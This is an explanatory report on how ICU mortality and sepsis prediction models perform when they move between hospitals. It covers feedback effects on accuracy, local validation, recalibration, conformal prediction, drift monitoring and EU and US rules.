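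The Connecticut team first tried the main hospital's models unchanged at three of the others. The models performed poorly there because the hospitals used different codes for departments and services. The team then trained separate models for each hospital, which predicted death with AUROCs of 0.888 to 0.925. Duke's model used only demographics, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs, which may help explain why it transferred within its network and the Connecticut models did not.

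Doctors helped choose when the tool should raise an alert. They found it more useful to learn that a young patient's risk had suddenly risen than that an 80-year-old's was still high. The tool therefore raises a red alert if the risk of death exceeds 20% or has risen by more than 10 percentage points since the day before. In tests at the main hospital, 48% of these alerts were correct, and they caught 71% of the cases that ended in death or hospice care.

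The developers measured the tool's effect on length of stay by comparing 15 units that had fully adopted it with 12 that had not. Between early 2021 and early 2023, the average stay rose by 0.22 days in the first group (from 4.76 to 4.98) and by 0.89 days in the second (from 4.96 to 5.85). They attribute the 0.67-day difference to the tool.

This estimate assumes that stays would have risen equally in both groups without the tool. Units were not randomly assigned to use it, and those whose doctors were eager to try it may also have been keener to shorten stays in other ways. The comparison left out patients who died or went to a hospice, so it offers no evidence on whether using the mortality predictions saved lives.

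### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan and elsewhere

The Epic model predicts sepsis, not death, but it is a useful example of one model adopted by hundreds of hospitals. Epic released the first version, a logistic regression, in 2018. An external test at the University of Michigan in 2021 found that it ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated, and other health systems later reported similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives a combined AUROC of 0.65 across external tests, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic reported.

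One likely cause is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order only once they already suspect an infection.

The Michigan hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). The change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts can overwhelm staff when an unusually large share of patients are very ill.

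The second version, released in 2022, is a gradient boosting model that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. At the thresholds in the table, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
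| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the four sites, and the second did better at all of them. But large differences between sites remained even after local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

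The last row in the table also reflects local testing habits. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. The AUROC therefore leaves out more patients at a hospital that is slow to run blood counts.

An AUROC calculated per hospital stay can also make the alerts seem more accurate than staff find them, because a high score at any point before sepsis begins can count as a success for the whole stay, while nurses have to deal with each alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

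### Ten randomized trials in intensive care

Randomized trials can show whether patients do better when staff see a model's predictions, which measures of accuracy can't. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found ten randomized trials published by November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerized decision support.

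In eight of the trials, at least one measure of the care process improved, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two trials reported fewer deaths, one testing a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early-warning system. Most of the trials found no consistent effect on patients' outcomes.

The two positive results show that predictions can save lives in some settings, but such trials test a whole package of alerts, staff training and responses, so they don't show that an accurate mortality model is enough. The trials are also little help in judging how well models transfer between hospitals, because many reports don't fully describe where the AI's training data came from or which version of the algorithm was tested. Readers often can't tell whether a hospital was using its own model or one from elsewhere.

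### The Pacmed Critical trial

Pacmed Critical had already been tested retrospectively at several Dutch hospitals when researchers planned to study its effect on decisions. *Predicting Intensive Care Unit Readmission* (van der Meijden, 2021) proposed two steps for Leiden. The first would compare the model's predictions with doctors' own estimates, without showing the doctors the predictions. If the model did better, a randomized trial would follow.

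The study registered in 2022 as NCT05497505 planned to enrol 1,500 patients at Amsterdam UMC and Leiden whom doctors already considered ready to leave the ICU. During some periods, but not others, doctors would see the model's prediction before making the final discharge decision. The main aim was to compare how well the model and ICU doctors predicted readmission or death within seven days, measured by AUROC and calibration. The researchers also planned to count changed discharge decisions, readmissions, deaths and days in hospital.

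The study began in March 2022 and was due to finish in June 2023. Its registration was last updated in August 2022, its status is now "unknown", and no results appear to have been published. The Santeon hospitals began using the software without a published result from this trial.

Even a completed trial might not have answered the main question. If 6% of patients returned or died, as at Amsterdam UMC in the earlier tests, and half of the 1,500 were in each kind of period, the difference in rates would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a fall from 6% to 4%. The model's AUROC would probably also have been lower than on past records, because patients whom doctors consider ready for discharge differ less in risk than all those who leave the ICU.

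### How acting on a prediction changes the data

Once staff act on a prediction, its accuracy depends partly on what they do. Suppose that under a hospital's usual care, 100 patients have a 60% risk of death and another 900 have a 5% risk, and a model predicts these risks correctly. The table shows what happens if staff change how they treat the 100 high-risk patients.

| Response to the high-risk patients | Deaths among them | All deaths | AUROC | SMR |
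|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 60 | 105 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Earlier treatment that halves their deaths | 30 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Withdrawal of treatment from many of them | 90 | 135 | 0.83 | 1.29 |

If the warnings save 30 lives, the model seems to have become worse. If they instead lead to 30 extra deaths, the model ranks patients better than before, although its predicted risks are too low for the high-risk group. Recalibration would raise those predictions to 90% and make the model look accurate again.

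Earlier treatment and the hospice transfers described above produce the same figures, though the transfers saved nobody. A hospital that looks only at deaths and predicted risks therefore can't tell them apart.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the predicted chance of survival for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this from the new data because no such patient received it.

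Sepsis alerts can distort the data used to evaluate them, making the alerts look more or less accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, a false alarm can become a recorded case of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. Conversely, early treatment that prevents organ failure can make a correct alert look false. A 2023 preprint of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, suggests considering such an effect when interpreting the Michigan test.

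### When better accuracy is a sign of harm

In the published version, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. Their mathematics covers a simple case with two groups of patients and one treatment. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group the model selects. The mix of patients doesn't change.

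In their main example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who would have benefited. They die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

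In this simple case, the meaning of a higher AUROC depends on what doctors did earlier:

| Before the model | With the model | A higher AUROC means | A lower AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
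| No one treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |

The first row covers rationing and decisions to limit care, and the second covers most warning systems. In the third row, low-risk patients stop receiving a treatment. If they do better without it, their risk falls further below that of the high-risk patients, so the AUROC rises.

Calibration has a similar problem. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no useful difference to treatment. If 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% died before doctors used the model, and 60% still die afterwards, either their treatment hasn't changed or the change had no effect. This holds exactly only in the simple case, because in a real ICU some patients with the same predicted risk could benefit while others are harmed, leaving the average unchanged.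 The result doesn't count against models that aren't meant to change outcomes, such as those used to compare units.

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table can't be used as a general test for harm. A model from another hospital is even harder to judge, because its AUROC may fall if the patients are more alike, the records differ, or staff successfully treat the people it flags. A silent test like Duke's measures the first two effects before the third can begin.

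Developers can also try to remove the effect of past decisions from the training data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A hospital would then need to record which decisions a prediction had affected, and it would have less data on the patients whose treatment doctors most often limit.

Another approach is to predict each patient's risk with and without a given treatment, such as ECMO. Such a model addresses the treatment decision more directly than one that predicts death under whatever care patients received. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it ideally needs data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, researchers must assume they have accounted for every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others did not.

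Both research groups favour cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign units, hospitals or care teams to see the predictions or not. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes, so the results don't depend on the model's apparent accuracy, which changes when the model is used. These trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may become outdated. Balcarcel and colleagues also warn that a benefit at the trial hospitals may not carry over to others, whose patients and treatments differ.

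## What can a hospital do before and after it adopts a model?

Few hospitals could run a cluster-randomized trial before adopting a model, but any hospital with electronic records can test the model on its own patients. The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step spoils the results of later ones.

1. Check the variable mapping. Staff compare each input with the source hospital's data, as in the last step of harmonisation. They also trace a few patients by hand, from the chart to the number that the model receives.
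2. Run a silent test on local patients.
3. Measure ranking and calibration, both overall and in groups such as trauma, sepsis and planned surgery.
4. Decide whether to use the model unchanged, recalibrate it, refit it or reject it.
5. Monitor it once staff use it.

A few weeks of live data are usually enough to find faults in the data feed, such as the renamed items and late predictions that Duke's team discovered. Measuring accuracy takes longer because the hospital must record enough deaths. A unit with 1,000 stays a year and a 6% death rate needs 20 months to record 100 of them. The hospital can save time by also running the model on past stays, if it uses only data that existed when each prediction would have been made.

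### How many deaths a local test needs

Many tests include fewer than the traditional minimum of 100 deaths and 100 survivors. Debray and colleagues cite a review of COVID-19 prediction models in which 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 events.

Newer methods calculate the number of patients required from the precision that a hospital needs. The table gives approximate 95% margins for a unit with a 6% death rate and a model with an AUROC of 0.85. The last column shows the range of true risks that would be consistent with a predicted risk of 20% if the test found no overall error.

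| Deaths | Stays | Margin for the AUROC | Margin for the calibration intercept | True risk behind a predicted 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.26 | 16% to 25% |
| 100 | about 1,700 | ±0.05 | ±0.20 | 17% to 23% |
| 400 | about 6,700 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 | 18% to 22% |

If a hospital tests a model on a group of patients that includes 100 deaths, the margin of error for the AUROC is about as large as the average drop in AUROC when a model moves to a new hospital. The test can reveal a severe drop in the model's ability to rank patients by risk, but it can't distinguish a typical drop from none. Comparing the model with an existing severity score on the same patients is more precise, because chance differences between patients affect both.

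### Results from each hospital in turn

A small hospital may learn more from the developers' tests than from its own, if the developers had data from many hospitals and reported each hospital's results separately. Randomly splitting all the patients into training and test sets doesn't show how the model performs at a hospital it wasn't trained on, so Debray and colleagues prefer internal-external cross-validation. The developers train the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each hospital. They can then train the final model on all the data.

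The method gives an AUROC, intercept and slope for each hospital, and some of the variation between hospitals is due to chance. Suppose the AUROCs at 20 hospitals of similar size average 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.045, and chance alone would produce one of 0.035. The standard deviation of the true AUROCs is then √(0.045² − 0.035²), or about 0.028. A similar hospital that adopts the model can expect a true AUROC between roughly 0.77 and 0.89, a range that is more useful than the average.

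Debray and colleagues explain TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item reporting checklist that covers how a model's weights and performance differ between hospitals. They object to the word "validation" because it suggests that a model passes or fails, when a test should measure how well the model performs.

Debray and colleagues count MIMIC-III as grouped data too, since its patients come from five intensive care units. Developers who have only the Boston data could therefore leave out one unit at a time, train the model on the other four and test it on the one left out. The model would then face a different kind of patient, but not another hospital's laboratory, software or admission rules.

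### Three ways to recalibrate

The simplest correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds of death:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

Suppose a unit has 1,000 stays and 60 deaths, and the model predicted 100. The SMR is 0.6. Treating every patient as average gives a first approximation of the correction:

a ≈ log(60/940) − log(100/900) = −0.55

The small number of deaths makes this uncertain. The 95% margin is about

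1.96 / √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 0.26

so the right correction could be anywhere from −0.81 to −0.29. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% now gets about 13%, but any figure from 10% to 16% would be compatible with the data.

The approximate correction is too small when patients differ a lot in risk. If the 100 predicted deaths came from 800 patients with a 4% risk and 200 with a 34% risk, subtracting 0.55 would still leave 64 predicted deaths, and the hospital would need to subtract 0.64 instead. Statistical software finds the exact value by fitting a logistic regression in which only *a* can change.

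An SMR of 0.6 can also come from a mapping error, hospice transfers or unusually good care, so the hospital should look for the cause before it corrects anything.

Slope-and-intercept recalibration, also called Platt scaling, adds a second number:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The Dutch registry adjusts APACHE IV in this way, and the Boston neural network, which had a slope of 0.72 in eICU, needed the same kind of correction. With 60 deaths and a typical spread of risks, the margin of error for the slope b is about ±0.2, so a hospital could distinguish a slope of 0.7 from the ideal value of 1, but not a slope of 0.9.

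Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. It sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups whose death rates are in the wrong order. If five groups of equal size have death rates of 2%, 5%, 4%, 9% and 20%, it merges the second and third and gives both 4.5%. The resulting curve rises in steps and can follow almost any pattern, including one produced by chance. A step with 100 patients and six deaths has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. If the three patients with the highest predictions all died, the method would give the next patient with a prediction that high a risk of 100%.

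With 60 deaths, correcting only the intercept is usually safest. A few hundred deaths are enough to estimate the slope reasonably precisely, but isotonic recalibration is better suited to hospitals or registries with many more. The hospital should check any correction on patients admitted after those used to fit it.

### What recalibration can't repair

None of the three methods can put patients in a better order, and isotonic recalibration also creates ties between patients on the same step.

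Applying the same correction to every patient can also make the predictions worse for some of them. It would have done so at Amsterdam UMC, where the pooled readmission model overestimated risk only after cardiac surgery. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 stays in the example above followed planned surgery, and the model predicted 45 deaths among them but only 6 occurred, while its predictions for the other 700 were about right.

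A separate correction for the surgical patients would be about −2.2, but with only six deaths its margin of error is 0.8. The hospital should first check whether the model has an input for planned surgery and whether the local data record it correctly.

Missing data also limit recalibration, because correcting the final risk can't recover what the missing measurements would have shown about each patient. Pike removed measurements from eICU records, then used records with the same gaps to recalibrate models trained on other eICU hospitals. Recalibration restored more than half of the usual benefit of observation patterns when half of the measurements remained, but there was no clear benefit when only a quarter remained. When the last 12 hours of data were missing, log loss was 0.018 higher with observation patterns than with trends alone, and recalibration reduced the difference only to 0.008.

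The choice of remedy depends on which errors the local test finds:

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| An input has a different unit or meaning | Correct the mapping and repeat the test |
| Risks are too high or too low by a similar amount in every group | Intercept-only recalibration |
| Risks are also too extreme or too timid | Slope-and-intercept recalibration |
| Risks are wrong in one group | Look for a missing or faulty input, then consider a separate correction |
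| Ranking is much worse than a local model could achieve | Refit the model, if there are enough patients |
| Ranking is no better than that of the current severity score | Reject the model |

Refitting a model means re-estimating its weights using data from local patients. This raised the AUROC of the Dutch readmission model in Leiden from 0.72 to 0.79, but refitting needs far more data than recalibration does. In the comparisons described earlier, local mortality models needed between 500 and several thousand patients to become competitive, depending on their complexity. A hospital with fewer patients than that can refit a simple model with few inputs or keep using its severity score.

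### Conformal prediction

A doctor may also want to know when a prediction is too uncertain to use. Conformal prediction turns a model's predicted risk into a set of possible outcomes, which can contain survival, death, both or neither. With a target of 90%, the set includes the actual outcome for at least 90% of patients on average. This holds for any model, even a poor one, as long as the new patients come from the same distribution as those used to set the method's threshold.

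The method first gives each past patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the patient's actual outcome. A patient with a 30% predicted risk scores 0.7 if they died and 0.3 if they survived. With 999 past patients, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new patient, the set includes each outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, a patient with a 10% risk gets "survival", one with a 70% risk gets "death", and one with a 50% risk gets both.

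At another hospital the model may make larger errors, and then more than 10% of the actual outcomes score above the old threshold. In an extreme case, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage, the share of sets that include the true answer, fell to between 0.22 and 0.25, against a target of 0.90, when kidney disease models were applied to MIMIC patients. Every set from one of the models contained only one answer, which would normally indicate high confidence, but about three-quarters of the sets were wrong. The paper recommends coverage as an immediate signal of distribution shift, but a hospital can calculate it only once it knows the patients' true outcomes.

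Mortality models performed much better in a September 2026 study by You and colleagues, which tested conformal prediction across 82 eICU hospitals with at least 500 records each. The 106,488 records came from a version of eICU prepared for the GOSSIS-1 score, and the models predicted death in hospital from first-day data. The researchers used about 60% of the hospitals to train the models, 10% to choose how to group patients, 10% to set thresholds and 20% for testing. They repeated this with ten different allocations of the hospitals.

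The method finds the measurement whose availability varies most between hospitals, then sets separate thresholds for patients with and without it. It chose urine output in half of the allocations and the highest bicarbonate result in the other half. The table compares one shared threshold with the two separate ones. The gap is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90%. The last column shows what share of the patients who died had a set that included death.

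| Model | Threshold | Overall coverage | Gap, percentage points | Coverage of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Shared | 89.6% | 4.0 | 88.8% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 89.7% | 2.1 | 88.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Shared | 89.5% | 2.9 | 15.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Separate | 89.5% | 2.6 | 16.1% |
| Neural network | Shared | 89.8% | 2.9 | 44.6% |
| Neural network | Separate | 89.8% | 1.7 | 44.8% |

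Overall coverage stayed close to the target with either method, even though the thresholds were set without data from the test hospitals. Separate thresholds reduced the gap, but grouping patients into thirds by predicted risk reduced it further, to between 0.9 and 1.4 points. All the hospitals belonged to the same telehealth programme, so the methods could work less well in another country.

Most of the improvement also disappeared within individual hospitals. Averaged over the 76 test hospitals, separate thresholds reduced the gap by 0.5 points for logistic regression, made almost no difference for the neural network and increased it by 0.2 points for gradient boosting. Pooled results can mislead, as an invented example from You and colleagues shows. One hospital has 80% coverage for patients with a measurement and 100% for those without it, and the other has the reverse. When the two hospitals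 are pooled, both groups have exactly 90% coverage, yet neither hospital meets the target for both groups.

The low coverage of deaths is a more serious problem for a mortality model. When about 10% of patients die, a method can reach 90% overall coverage by predicting survival for nearly every patient. Logistic regression avoided this because its training gave deaths extra weight, which raised its predicted risks. Setting separate thresholds for each combination of risk group and outcome raised gradient boosting's coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 64% of patients then got a set containing both outcomes, which doesn't help a doctor.

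### Alarms for unfamiliar patients and for drift

Once a model is in use, the hospital can detect changes in the model's inputs long before it can measure how they affect accuracy. Simple checks are often the most useful, such as tracking the daily share of patients who have a value for each input. When the Boston hospital changed its bedside software in 2008, this check would have shown within days that heart rate values were no longer appearing under their old code.

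Statistical alarms for subtler changes are harder to use. A hospital that tests 50 inputs every week at the usual 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a week when nothing has changed. A real change may also be harmless. In the regional eICU comparison by Singh and colleagues, significant differences between patients hardly affected accuracy. Detectors of unfamiliar patients also miss changes in risk among patients who look familiar, as the Dutch detector did with cardiac surgery patients.

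Outcomes provide more direct evidence, but they accumulate slowly. A unit that expects 100 deaths a year expects about 8 a month, and chance alone can produce anywhere from 3 to 14. Its monthly SMR could therefore range from about 0.4 to 1.7 even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

A cumulative sum chart uses the same deaths more efficiently by adding up evidence from one patient to the next. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the chart changes by the following amount after each patient with predicted risk p:

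log(2 / (1 + p)) if the patient dies, and log(1 / (1 + p)) if the patient survives

For a patient with a 10% risk of death, a death adds 0.60 to the chart's running total and a survival subtracts 0.10. The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a set limit. If every patient had a 10% risk and the limit were 4.5, the chart would take roughly 150 patients to detect a true doubling of the odds of death, or about two months at 1,000 stays a year. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and detecting a fall in mortality requires a second chart. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

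The chart can't identify the cause of an alarm, because sicker patients, a faulty input, worse care and decisions influenced by the predictions can all change the number of deaths. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who will investigate alarms and what staff will use if the model must be switched off. It should also record every prediction and the model version that made it.

Overall conformal coverage would be a poor way to detect that a mortality model is failing, because it can stay near its target even when the prediction sets leave out death for most of the patients who die.

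### What EU and US rules require in December 2026

In the European Union, software that helps doctors make decisions about individual patients is generally a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the software works as intended and to keep collecting evidence about its performance after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that AI-enabled medical devices remain high-risk after a political agreement in May 2026.

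Those extra duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use must comply from 2 December 2027. The earlier date could apply to a model used to ration intensive care beds, because the list includes emergency patient triage.

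As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to use data suited to the setting where the system will operate, and to monitor its performance after sale. Hospitals must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change in advance. A hospital that makes such a modification can become responsible for the provider's duties. Refitting a model could count as a substantial modification, but it is less clear whether a simple intercept correction would.

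The Act sets no minimum AUROC or minimum number of deaths for a local test. Technical standards may give more detail, but according to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the AI Act, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's wider proposal on device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German association TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent inspections could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out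 such inspections, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them.

US rules also place most duties on manufacturers, and many apply only if the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis of each recommendation. A neural network that shows only a probability may not meet that condition. If the software is a device, a December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then recalibrate or retrain the model within that plan without a new application.

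A 2024 federal rule addressed local accuracy more directly by requiring certified hospital record software to show users certain facts about the predictive models its developer supplied, including any external testing and, where available, their validity in local data. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement. None of these three US measures requires a hospital to test a mortality model on its own patients before using it.
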